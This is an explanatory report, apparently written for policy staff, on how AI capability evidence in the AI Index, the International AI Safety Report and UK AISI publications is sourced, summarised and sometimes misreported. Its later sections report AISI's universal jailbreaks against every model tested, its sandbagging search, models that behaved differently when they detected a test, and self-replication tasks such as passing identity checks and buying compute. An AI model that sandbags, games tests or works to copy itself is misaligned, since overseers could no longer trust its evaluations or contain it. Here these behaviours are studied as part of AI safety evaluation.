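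The people behind the two reports also overlap. Nestor Maslej of Stanford, whom the Index lists as a contributor to its technical chapter, helped write the safety report. So did Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who co-wrote an essay on long documents that the Index's chapter cites. The overlap isn't improper, since few people work on measuring AI and both reports need them, but it makes the reports less of a check on each other than they appear to be.

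Suppose a figure has a 5% chance of being seriously wrong. If two reports obtained it from separate tests with unrelated errors, the chance that both were wrong would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If both copied it from one database, the chance would still be 5%. A third report, a newspaper story or a minister's answer based on those reports would not reduce it.

Confirming a benchmark score requires someone else to run the test. Google and Epoch AI measured Gemini 2.5 Pro on GPQA Diamond separately, and their results support each other. But both used the same questions, so leaked answers would have raised both scores. A claim about general scientific ability needs support from a different test, preferably one with a different format.

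### Tracing an Index figure to its first source

Tracing a figure usually takes a few steps, shown here for the 93.0% on GPQA Diamond.

1. Find the chart in the chapter and read its credit line and footnote. The credit here is to Epoch AI, and the footnote leads to Epoch's benchmark pages. The text calls the figure "mean accuracy", which probably refers to an average over repeated runs of one model. It is not the average of all models.
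2. Download the chart's data from the public folder that accompanies the Index, and look for the unrounded value, the date and the model, which the chapter's text on GPQA does not name.
3. Open the source and check who ran the test. Epoch normally runs GPQA Diamond itself. If the entry points to a developer's announcement, the developer is the first source. Leaderboards change, so use a saved copy from near the Index's export date (March 2026 for the Arena charts).
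4. Follow the human baseline separately, because it usually has a different origin. The 81.2% goes back to the paper that introduced GPQA in 2023.
5. Calculate the margin if the source gives none. For 93.0% on 198 questions, it is about 3.6 points either way.
6. Cite the first source for the score, and cite the Index only for what its editors added, such as the scaling to a human baseline.

Tracing a statistic to its source can also show that it means something different from what it seems to. The Index's highlights include a warning of "error rates up to 42% on widely used evaluations", which refers to invalid questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The vertical axis of the chart behind this figure is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious items that reviewers confirmed as faulty. That share could be far higher than the share of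 faulty questions in the whole test. Before telling a committee that 42% of a benchmark is wrong, a writer should check which of the two the original paper, by Truong and colleagues (2025), measured. If that remains unclear, the writer should leave the figure out.

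## Synthesising capability evidence in the International AI Safety Report

The AI Index compiles figures, while the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) also interprets the research on a question and states the conclusion in sentences that a minister can use. Such a sentence is more useful to an official than a table of scores, but it is harder to check because the reader sees the conclusion and not how the evidence was weighed.

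### Who writes and reviews it

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task. The first edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, and two shorter updates followed that year, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025). The second edition appeared on 3 February 2026. The UK government commissioned it, and the UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal chairs the project, with two lead writers and a team of more than 30. The publicised figure of "over 100 experts" also includes advisers and reviewers.

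Governments and international bodies nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) count 29 countries plus the UN, the OECD and the EU in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a notice on the chair's website. The countries include China and India but not the United States. The panel gave only technical feedback, and it endorses no policy. The phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations" covers all 32 nominators, but a briefing by the think tank BISI, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, overstates the number of countries by listing more than 30 "alongside" the international bodies.

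Outside specialists first review early drafts. The panel, senior academic advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society then review the combined text. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose models the report assesses. The writers decide which comments to adopt and have full discretion over the content, so no company or government can veto any of it.

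The International AI Safety Report aims to help governments with what it calls the evidence dilemma. AI changes quickly and evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench a measure that does not work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to harm. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, including on which error to prefer. This rule allows governments that disagree about regulation to accept the same account of the facts, but the report doesn't always keep strictly to it. The section on forecasts calls contingency planning "essential", and the section on cyberattacks lists three aims that policymakers "must" balance. This advice is mild, but officials who cite the report as pure description should know that it is there.

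### How it marks sources and confidence

An asterisk beside a reference number marks an industry source. In the capability chapter, the companies' own publications on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have one, and Epoch AI's data does not. Sources without an asterisk are not necessarily independent of industry. The references for AlphaFold 3 and PaLM-E have none, although Google researchers helped build both systems.

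The asterisks are most useful where companies supply nearly all the evidence. In a table on trends in cyber threats, 11 of the 14 sources quoted have an asterisk. The executive summary has no references, and therefore no asterisks. A minister who reads only the summary can't tell which findings rest on companies' accounts of their own products.

The International AI Safety Report uses no fixed confidence scale in its chapters on capabilities and cyberattacks. In the cyber table, AI is "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in one kind of attack and "likely" to have contributed to another. The report bases these judgements on attackers reporting or showing the use of AI and on the task being within AI's abilities, but it gives no probability ranges. A civil servant used to the IPCC's scale or an intelligence agency's may therefore read an unintended probability into these words.

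### What the capability chapter contains

The main evidence is the Epoch AI chart of four benchmarks, some of which are much closer to saturation than others. Leading models had passed 80% on GPQA Diamond by 2025. Their scores on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems vetted by more than 60 mathematicians, had risen from under 2% in 2024 to about 25% for GPT-5. About a quarter of the FrontierMath problems are at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and another quarter are research questions. A score of 25% therefore does not by itself establish research ability, although Bengio and colleagues mention some success on the hardest problems.

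A second chart shows that one model, s1, scores higher on GPQA Diamond and on a mathematics test when it uses more computing power to answer. The International AI Safety Report concludes that a system's effective capabilities can change after its developers have finished building it. A score quoted in a policy document without the elicitation method may therefore understate what the same model can do for a user with more computing power.

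The chapter then condenses the evidence into two lists:

| "Most experts agree" that systems can | "Most experts agree" that systems cannot |
|---|---|
| Converse fluently in many languages | Carry out projects of several days independently |
| Write and debug code for narrow, well-defined tasks | Avoid false statements with very high reliability |
| Create highly realistic images and short video clips | Do useful physical work, such as housework |
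| Solve well-posed, exam-style maths and science problems at graduate level | Solve maths and science problems that need novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning |
| Contribute to research, for example with literature reviews | Perform as well in languages with little digital presence as in English |

The lists are easy to copy, but much of their meaning is in the qualifiers. The fourth ability is limited to "well-posed, exam-style" problems, so a briefing that shortens it to "solves graduate-level science problems" contradicts the fourth inability. Because the lists describe systems at the end of 2025, later documents should report them in the past tense.

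The International AI Safety Report cites no survey for "most experts agree". More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which provides some check on the claim, but they are not a random sample of the field, and a disclaimer says the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any one of them. A safer wording for a briefing would be "the report's writers judge that most experts agree".

### The evaluation gap

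The evaluation gap means that test performance does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. The International AI Safety Report attributes the gap to three limitations of common tests: many are outdated, models may have trained on their questions, and they cover a narrow set of tasks. It adds that most developers neither track nor disclose whether test questions were in the training data. A buyer or regulator therefore usually can't find this out from the developer's documents.

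Several studies in the chapter show the gap. In one, an agent wrote code that worked, but people had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. An automated test of whether the program runs would have missed these problems. In another, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia, so a ministry in Addis Ababa would learn little from a score based mainly on American questions.

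Studies of people working with AI also give mixed results. Some find that software developers finish certain tasks 20–30% faster with an AI assistant. A recent one found that AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks, although they believed it had made them faster. These results are compatible because the tasks and the people differ. But the programmers' mistaken belief is a reason not to use staff surveys to confirm what a benchmark suggests.

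Test results can overstate or understate what a system will do in practice. The International AI Safety Report says in its capability chapter that tests often overstate how useful a system will be. Its section on cyberattacks adds that tests can understate risk, either because testers fail to draw out what a model can do or because a model fails at a point where a human attacker could easily step in. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, which could hide a dangerous ability. Officials therefore can't correct for the gap by marking every score down, which may be sensible when buying software but would be reckless when assessing a threat.

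The executive summary mentions the evaluation gap under risk management, a page after the claims about capabilities. The press release, which AAP carried, mentions models that behave differently when tested but omits the more ordinary point that good scores often don't carry over into useful work.

Each section of the chapter also has a passage on missing evidence. For current capabilities, the gaps include the lack of an agreed way to classify them and of a single, continuously updated synthesis. The International AI Safety Report counts itself among the "static snapshots". For the development of AI, the gap is secrecy, especially about systems that companies use only internally. These passages rarely reach a briefing, but they can help a committee decide what to ask for, because a legislature can demand missing disclosures but not scientific methods that don't yet exist.

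### Forecasts and scenarios

The forecasts begin from time horizons. At 80% success, systems could complete software tasks of about 30 minutes in 2025, and that length had doubled about every seven months. If the trend continues, the length after *m* months is

30 minutes × 2^(*m*/7)

Starting from the end of 2025, this gives about five hours at the end of 2027. Bengio and colleagues round the results to "several hours" by 2027 and "several days" by 2030. "Several days" covers a wide range, since the formula gives 58 hours (about seven working days) at the start of 2030 and 190 hours (about 24 working days) at the end. They warn that the trend comes from well-specified tasks, without the incomplete information and limited resources of real projects.

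A writer citing the forecast for computing power should read past the summary box, because the body of the section gives a different figure. According to the box, the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030. The body forecasts growth of about five times a year, reaching roughly 3,000 times today's level by 2030. Fivefold annual growth gives a factor of 125 after three years and 3,125 after five, so the two figures may start from different dates. The section does not explain the difference, so a briefing that quotes either figure should give the starting year.

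Some of the forecasts come from surveys, so the disagreement between forecasters can be measured. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress in the next few years would compress six years of advances into two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% when they assumed that AI systems would outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Forecasters may therefore disagree about speed largely because they disagree about whether AI will be able to do research.

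For the overall direction, the writers use four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD:

- Progress stalls. Systems quickly do tasks that take people hours, but they remain unreliable and need a lot of supervision.
- Progress slows. Systems are useful assistants that can operate a computer but do not learn new skills well.
- Progress continues. Systems complete many professional digital tasks that would take a person a month, under high-level direction.
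- Progress accelerates. Systems match or surpass people in cognitive tasks and work like human remote employees.

The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible, and the report assigns them no probabilities. This accurately reflects the lack of consensus, but a reader may assume that each has a 25% chance or that the truth lies in the middle. The scenarios are more useful for testing policies. Before introducing a law, a minister should know whether it would make sense only under the fourth scenario.

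### "Reliably" and the half-hour task

The International AI Safety Report says in its opening list of key developments that agents can "reliably complete some tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour". The evidence is the time horizon at 80% success, so agents fail about one time in five on tasks of that length, which most people who employ a programmer would not call reliable. Bengio and colleagues write in the body of the report that 80% is probably below the standard for unsupervised use in many professional settings, but this caveat does not appear at the front.

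The word "some" is a partial defence, because the agents may succeed every time at certain tasks, but an average doesn't show whether they do. Also, if an agent has an independent 80% chance of success at each task, it will complete five in a row only 33% of the time.

The press release raises the figure to tasks of "multiple hours", again without giving a success rate. The body supports this only at 50% success, where the time horizon is between two and two and a half hours. At four hours, success falls below 25%. Readers of both documents will find half an hour in one and several hours in the other, with no explanation that the success rate has changed. The chair's office reissued the release two days later to add a link and a quotation, but didn't change the claim.

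A corrected version is only a few words longer: "In tests in 2025, AI agents succeeded roughly four times out of five on well-specified programming tasks that take a person about half an hour."

### The 77% figure

According to the executive summary, an AI agent in one competition "identified 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software". The competition was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Teams built systems that search open-source software for security flaws and repair them without human help.

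*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied the final with access to the organisers' data. Seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credit. The software was real, but the organisers had made most of the flaws by hand, basing them on old flaws but writing new versions that could not have appeared in a language model's training data. They also supplied harnesses, small programs that feed input to the software under test and give the search for flaws a starting point.

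The systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70, which makes the share found 77%, the figure Cybersecurity Dive and CyberScoop both reported for the finalists as a group. An undated editor's note on DARPA's page has since corrected the total to 63, which raises the share to 86%.

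| Version | Who found the flaws | What the flaws were | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | An AI agent | Present in real software | 77% |
| Body of the cyber section | One AI system | Introduced by the organisers | 77% |
| DARPA, corrected | Seven teams' systems together | Introduced by the organisers | 86% |

The body of the report correctly says that the flaws were planted, but the summary omits this. Both credit one system with the combined result of seven. The 77% figure supports this reading, because no whole number of flaws out of 63 rounds to 77% (48 would be 76% and 49 would be 78%). Using the old total of 70 is easier to excuse, since the report may have been finished before DARPA changed the total.

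Omitting the word "planted" changes the meaning more than using a wrong denominator does. Nobody knows how many flaws a large piece of real software contains, so nobody can calculate what share a system has found. The organisers could state a percentage only because they had planted the flaws themselves. A hospital manager who reads the summary might conclude that one agent could find three-quarters of the weaknesses in the hospital's systems, which the contest did not measure.

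The key points of the cyber section also say the 77% result placed the agent "in the top 5% of over 400 (mostly human) teams". That ranking closely matches a different contest, which the company Hack The Box ran with Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks. It can't describe DARPA's final, which had seven teams and no human players. In the Hack The Box contest, teams had 48 hours to solve 20 puzzles in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), according to the company's *AI vs Human* (2025). CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* reports that the best AI team finished just outside the top 20 among 403 human teams, or in about the top 5%. Five of the eight AI teams solved 19 of the 20 puzzles, or 95%.

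The key point therefore almost certainly combines results from two competitions. The body of the section never mentions a top-5% finish, so readers have no reference to check. The press release gives the ranking without the 77% figure, so it does not have this problem. No correction to the report is known.

One caveat to the ranking is that the best human teams kept pace with the AI agents, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) describes a similar pattern in other competitions, where Claude often placed in the top quarter but trailed the best teams on the hardest challenges. Bengio and colleagues give a sharper contrast in the body of the report, where one AI system finished in the top 3% of a contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional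 one.

Correcting the 77% doesn't make the evidence uniformly weaker. The combined share is higher than the report states, and the 18 unplanted flaws are better evidence of real-world ability than any percentage of planted ones. The contest also gave up to six points for a repair and at most two for proving that a flaw existed, so its results bear on defence at least as much as on attack. An accurate sentence would be:

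In the 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven AI-driven systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source software, as well as 18 unplanted ones.

### How far to rely on it

BISI calls the report the most comprehensive international scientific assessment of general-purpose AI risks to date, and its breadth is a good reason for officials to use it. It also includes results that don't fit a simple account, such as the slowdown among experienced programmers, and identifies where experts disagree. Governments with very different policies nominated the panel, so a delegation can cite the report in a negotiation without seeming to rely on its own country's experts.

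The criticisms of the report mostly concern the pages officials are most likely to read. A summary has to drop most of what a chapter contains, but it could have kept "four times out of five" and "planted by the organisers", which are only a few words each. Shortening also doesn't explain the link between the 77% and the top 5%, which someone must have added. A few errors are unsurprising in a report with more than 1,400 references, and two bad sentences don't make the chapters untrustworthy, but they are a reason to trace any figure from the summary before repeating it.

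The lack of a confidence scale is easier to defend. Much of the evidence is too limited to support a probability, and a range such as 66–100% would suggest a calculation that nobody has made. But confidence terms, unlike likelihood terms, don't need probabilities, and the report already discusses the quality of the evidence and the extent of agreement in prose. Fixed terms would let readers compare sections and see when a judgement had changed between editions.

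Reliance on companies is harder to avoid, because developers hold much of the information about their models and about attackers who misuse them. The asterisks at least make this reliance visible in the body of the report, and repeating them in the executive summary would take very little effort.

### The eight reporting items

The table applies the eight items to the capability evidence in the 2026 edition.

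| Item | What the report provides |
|---|---|
| Model, version and date | The benchmark chart names its tests and period, but the text often has only "leading models" |
| Who ran the test | References and asterisks in the body, nothing in the executive summary |
| Tasks, runs and margin | The time-horizon study's 170 tasks, but no error margins for the main scores in the text |
| Elicitation | A good general explanation, but no settings or state of safeguards beside the main scores |
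| Human baseline | Professionals' working times for the time horizons, but no score for the "PhD-level experts" on GPQA |
| Known faults | A thorough general account of contamination and outdated tests, seldom attached to a particular score |
| Real-world claim | Careful limits in the body, some of which the front pages lose |
| Evidence cutoff | Research published before December 2025, stated in the introduction |

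A single table row cannot show how much the human baseline varies. In its section on biological risks, for example, the International AI Safety Report does state that a model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Readers can usually find the missing margins and settings in the original study that the report cites.

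## UK government capability papers and tests since Bletchley

A week before the Bletchley summit of November 2023, the UK government published three papers on AI, none based on its own tests. The summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which synthesises other people's research, and to the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs its own tests. Two years later the institute reported on more than 30 systems it had examined. Officials now have better evidence, but the terms on which they get it make it hard for anyone else to check.

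### The October 2023 papers

The main document, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, was a discussion paper for the summit, not a statement of policy. It took all its evidence on capabilities from outside sources. GPT-4's exam results came from OpenAI's technical report, and a chart of rising scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, two broad collections of test questions, came from an outside researcher. To show how fast models were improving, *Frontier AI* stated that GPT-3.5 scored below most humans on "calculus questions" while GPT-4 scored around the median. It gave no source, score or test name, so a reader can't tell whether the humans were schoolchildren or mathematicians.

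The same paper qualified its opinion survey figures but did not yet do the same for test scores. It cited surveys in which the median researcher saw a greater than 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2035, and a footnote gave the number of respondents (406, 296 and 734) and the response rates (17% to 20%).

"Capabilities and risks from frontier AI", the UK government's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, described safety testing as "ad-hoc, with no established standards, scientific grounding or engineering best practices". It said nobody knew whether AI helped more than a web search with biology and chemistry, because studies had not yet compared the two. It also said that no current system could replicate autonomously, meaning copy itself to other computers and keep itself running, but that agents could perform some of the relevant tasks. It based this on a study by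 ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR, of four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude. A footnote reports that the agents were inconsistent at listing the top ten BBC news stories and failed to identify a company's new employees. The footnote gives no success rate, so later readers could not use it to measure progress.

The Government Office for Science wrote the second paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), after consulting more than 50 experts. The paper listed "limited evaluation tools" and disagreement over how to measure progress among the barriers to monitoring AI. Its evidence on agents was limited to "hard to verify claims" that a program called AutoGPT had built an app. It also warned that many of the experts who thought artificial general intelligence was near had a commercial interest in it. The experts consulted gave arrival dates from 2025 to 2070, and some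 said it would never arrive.

The third paper, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, is an intelligence-style assessment covering 18 months. It draws on research, expert views and intelligence assessments, and contains no test scores.

### How the papers worded likelihood

Annex B has the most precise language of the three because it prints the British probability yardstick. Its judgement that generative AI was "unlikely" to fully automate computer hacking by 2025 therefore means a chance of 25–35%. Readers can also check such judgements afterwards. It rated as "highly unlikely" (10–20%) the prospect that open-source models would be more capable than the leading commercial ones by 2025, and at the end of that year the AI Security Institute, using outside data, put open models four to eight months behind. One correct forecast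 is weak evidence of good judgement, but readers cannot test the assessment's statement that synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026 at all, because "could" is not on the yardstick and no outcome would prove the statement wrong.

The discussion paper repeated one of Annex B's judgements, that AI will "almost certainly" lower the barriers for less sophisticated attackers. It did not reprint the yardstick, so readers could not tell from the paper that the phrase meant a probability of at least 95%.

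A mismatch between the papers affects their most quoted claim. The Government Office for Science wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI, though many experts considered it "highly unlikely". On Annex B's yardstick, "highly unlikely" means a 10–20% chance. The office probably meant much less, because elsewhere in the paper it described the experts' view as "very low likelihood". The Journal's *Insufficient evidence to rule out threat to humanity from AI* (2023) included that phrase in the article, but its headline gave only the first half of the judgement. The headline is accurate but not very informative, since evidence can rule out very few claims about the future. Officials drafting such passages should give the estimate first and then say that certainty is impossible.

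The web pages for the discussion paper and Annex B are now marked "Updated 28 April 2025", but Annex B still refers to "the next 18 months". A reader who counted from the update would place the forecast in the wrong years.

### From borrowing scores to running tests

The government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the Bletchley summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its mission, according to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute says that eleven countries and the leading companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed at the summit to collaborate on safety evaluations.

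Three months later, AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) described a staff of two dozen researchers and partnerships with 22 organisations. James (2024), in *AI Safety Institute's approach to evaluations*, listed four methods the institute planned to use: automated capability tests, red-teaming (in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses), uplift studies and tests of agents. The 2023 papers contained little or no original evidence from any of these methods.

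In May 2024, AISI (2024) published its first results on leading models' abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry, biology and agent tasks, and on the strength of their safeguards. Depending on the test, AISI recorded whether a model complied with a harmful request, answered correctly or completed a task. A briefing should report these measures separately, because a model can comply with a dangerous request but give instructions that don't work. A language model graded some of the answers, and where necessary staff compared a sample of its marks with human graders' marks.

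That month AISI released the software it used to run tests. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* presented the release as a step towards a consistent approach to testing worldwide. In late 2024, AISI and its US counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and named both models in the published results.

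### What government access adds

Developers give AISI access to versions of their models, in some cases before release or with different safeguards from the public version. Early access gives officials time to warn a developer or prepare a response before a model with a dangerous ability is launched.

AISI also writes its own questions. For biology and chemistry, it uses two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. Keeping the sets private makes contamination much less of a concern than with GPQA Diamond, and the open-ended format means a model gets no help from multiple-choice options.

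AISI's staff can attack safeguards openly because the companies cooperate. They have found a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request, for every system they have tested. An expert needed 10 minutes to find one for requests about biological misuse on one model, and more than seven hours on another model released six months later. This comparison covers only two models and one of the best-defended subjects, and AISI reports much less progress for some other systems and subjects. AISI also compared models' GPQA scores with their resistance to attack and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, meaning that capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance). A department therefore can't infer from a high benchmark score that a model is hard to misuse.

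Public bodies can also fund experiments with people. In one AISI study, non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with a group that had only the internet. The 2023 discussion paper had noted that this kind of comparison with web search was missing.

### What it costs

Outsiders can't repeat most of these tests. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and its main public report doesn't name the models or their developers. Its test software is public, but a researcher would also need the tasks and the exact version of the model to repeat a test.

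AISI has good reason to keep its tasks secret, since published questions about weapons would help people trying to build them and would soon end up in training data. Its decision not to name the models is harder to justify. AISI says it wants to show trends, not rank companies, and developers may be readier to grant early access if a poor result won't appear under their name. But an official choosing a chatbot for a government department can't tell whether it is the model that resisted attack for seven hours or the one that failed after 10 minutes.

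Access also depends on the developers. AISI often can't fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen material), and gives this as one reason its results may understate what models can do. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute, argued in *Safety first?* that AISI's approach was failing to provide appropriate assurance that AI systems are safe. It called for statutory powers to replace voluntary access, and for tests in specific settings with each sector's regulators. Statutory powers would secure access that a company might otherwise refuse, but to make its results repeatable, AISI would also have to give a second trusted laboratory the same tasks and model.

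For its first two years, AISI shared its findings mainly with the government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Legislators and the public had much less information until December 2025.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the report as a summary "designed to cut through hype and misinformation". The report covers systems released between 2022 and October 2025. Unless a caption says otherwise, AISI ran each task 10 times on each model. It calculated the standard error from the variation in success rates between tasks, so that repeating a task did not make the results look more precise than they were.

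Many of the report's charts include a line for the best score so far, which can never fall. Random variation also pushes this line up as AISI tests more models, because a lucky result stays until a better one replaces it. This could produce small rises, but not the large ones in the report.

The comparisons with experts are also easy to misread. The executive summary states that models exceed the expert baseline in biology and chemistry "by up to 60%", which is a relative figure. The experts scored 38% on the biology questions, so a score 60% higher is 38 × 1.6, or about 61%. Reading the 60% as percentage points would give 98%. The summary calls the comparison group "PhD-level experts", but a caption explains that it also included equivalent professionals, such as people with at least four years in biosecurity policy. They may be well qualified, but they don't necessarily work in a laboratory.

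AISI also looked for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model in a test. An automated monitor searched more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests for signs of it and found none. If the transcripts were independent, zero cases in 2,700 would put the true rate below about 0.11% with 95% confidence. That limit applies only to sandbagging the monitor can find, and AISI acknowledges that there may be other kinds. In a few cases, however, models detected that they were being tested and acted differently.

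The AI Security Institute (AISI) aims to publish regular editions. It lists among its February 2026 posts an account of open questions in testing, from the international network it belongs to, and the announcement of a partnership on voice AI. A later edition would be most useful to officials if it kept some of the same tasks, so that they could compare its scores with those from 2025.

### The self-replication result

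The Trends Report returns to replication, which the 2023 discussion paper had addressed in a footnote about news stories. The AI Security Institute built a benchmark called RepliBench, with 20 tests of skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The reported result uses 11 of the 20 tests, and the report does not explain why it omits the other nine. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

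The rise is too large to be chance. With only 11 tasks, the simple margin-of-error formula gives up to 29 points either way on a score of 60%, and even the bottom of that range is far above 5%. But the margin is so wide that a change from 60% to 70% in the next edition would not be evidence of progress.

A 60% average also does not mean that a model has a 60% chance of replicating. To do so, it would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI found that models do best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggle to install themselves on new machines and stay there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model succeeds at four stages 90%, 80%, 50% and 20% of the time. The average is 60%, but if the stages are independent, the chance of completing all four is

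0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.072

or about 7%. The real chance could be higher, because a model might retry a stage that it had failed, or lower, because the tests are simplified and nobody is trying to stop the model.

AISI concludes that models are "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", but the Trends Report has no probability scale. The yardstick defines "unlikely" as a 25–35% chance, which would be alarming for an event this serious and is almost certainly not what AISI meant. A judgement this important should include a numerical range or an explicit statement that nobody can estimate one.

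The tests also measure what a model can do when given the task, not whether it would try unprompted. AISI reports no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. A government may still care about the ability, because a person could instruct a model to copy itself.

### How others repeated the result

The report first loses detail in its own executive summary, which states that success rates "went from 5% to 60%" and that no model has been seen to attempt replication spontaneously. The summary omits the number of tasks, their simplified form and the judgement that real-world success is unlikely, all of which are in the body.

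Commentators repeated different parts of AISI's findings on self-replication. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported "fast increases in self-replication capabilities" in its opening sentence, which could suggest that models already replicate to some extent. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a note from the law firm CMS, repeated the summary's caveat that models don't attempt self-replication spontaneously. That caveat doesn't address whether an attempt would succeed. *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, from the AI auditing firm BABL AI, came closest to the original. It described success at "tasks associated with self-replication" in controlled environments and gave examples.

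In its press release, the UK government described the results overall as "controlled tests, not real-world use". No minister is known to have quoted the self-replication figure, and Baroness Lloyd's remark in the Lords about a sharp rise in capabilities was too general to convey it.

A briefing could report these results in two sentences: "In AISI's controlled tests of 11 simplified tasks involved in self-replication, the best AI model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI found that models still struggle with the later stages and judges that they would be unlikely to replicate in the real world."

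### The eight reporting items

The table compares the main discussion paper of 2023 with the Trends Report.

| Item | *Frontier AI*, 2023 | Frontier AI Trends Report, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model, version and date | Names models such as GPT-4, but seldom the version or the date of the test | Gives release dates but no model names |
| Who ran the test | Developers and outside researchers, usually credited in footnotes | AISI, with outside data for some comparisons |
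| Tasks, runs and margin | Almost nothing for test scores, although survey sizes appear | Usually 10 runs per task, with standard errors on many charts and the number of tasks for some tests |
| Elicitation | A general explanation of prompts and tools, without settings | Some detail on tools and computing limits, but rarely the state of safeguards for a given score |
| Human baseline | "Most humans", with no description | Experts' scores and a short description of who they were |
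| Known faults | Memorised answers and sensitivity to wording | Simplified tasks, possible underestimates and automated grading |
| Real-world claim | Cautious, with disagreements between experts | Clear limits in the body, some of which the summary omits |
| Evidence cutoff | None stated, and the "updated" date is misleading | Systems released up to October 2025 |

The Trends Report is better than the 2023 paper on most items but worse on the first, because that paper's readers could at least look up GPT-4. AISI could name the models without revealing any dangerous task, as it did in the 2024 joint tests.

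## How parliamentary research offices explain benchmarks

Few legislators will read the AI Index or AISI's Trends Report themselves. Many depend on a research office inside the legislature, whose staff condense such documents into a few pages and so often decide which details of a score a member sees. An office can also test AI on its own work. When the US Congressional Research Service (CRS) did so, the models did far worse than their benchmark scores would lead a member to expect.

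### What the offices do

The UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) briefs both Houses on research evidence. The US Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers questions from members of Congress and writes reports for them, while the Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes and assesses new technologies. The European Parliament has a research service and a panel of members, STOA, that commissions studies on science and technology. Both are separate from the European Commission's in-house scientists. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology runs TAB, the German Bundestag's technology assessment office.

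Congress particularly needs such help. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* explains that civil servants develop much of the policy in a parliamentary system, while the US system leaves Congress to write the laws. Few members of Congress are specialists in science or technology. The offices' own staff also have many subjects to cover. In June 2026 alone, POST published briefings on vape components, small-scale solar power, support for families with young children, and AI for cyber resilience.

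An office that serves every party can't appear to take sides. *Regulating AI* (Harris, 2025), a Congressional Research Service report, describes what congressional actions "might" focus on and lists options without choosing one. That style works less well for test scores, because the choice of score can favour one side even when the number is correct. A briefing can make AI look formidable by citing only GPQA Diamond, or feeble by citing only the AI Index's clock-reading result. A non-partisan writer should explain why a test is relevant to the bill or inquiry, and include a result that points the other way if there is one.

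The offices also work to members' deadlines. According to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*, CRS director Karen Donfried told a hearing in June 2026 that if a member's office wants a fully cited memo at very short notice, CRS may call the staffer to ask what the member most urgently needs to know. She promised that whatever CRS then sends will be accurate. But an accurate test score can still mislead a member if the reply leaves out what the test measured.

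Length is a constraint, though. The sourced paragraph on Gemini 2.5 Pro that could replace the "PhD-level" claim takes about 140 words, roughly a tenth of CRS's two-page In Focus format. A short briefing therefore has room for one or two properly reported scores, and a writer who wants to include six will have to give them as bare percentages.

### Looking for a briefing on AI testing

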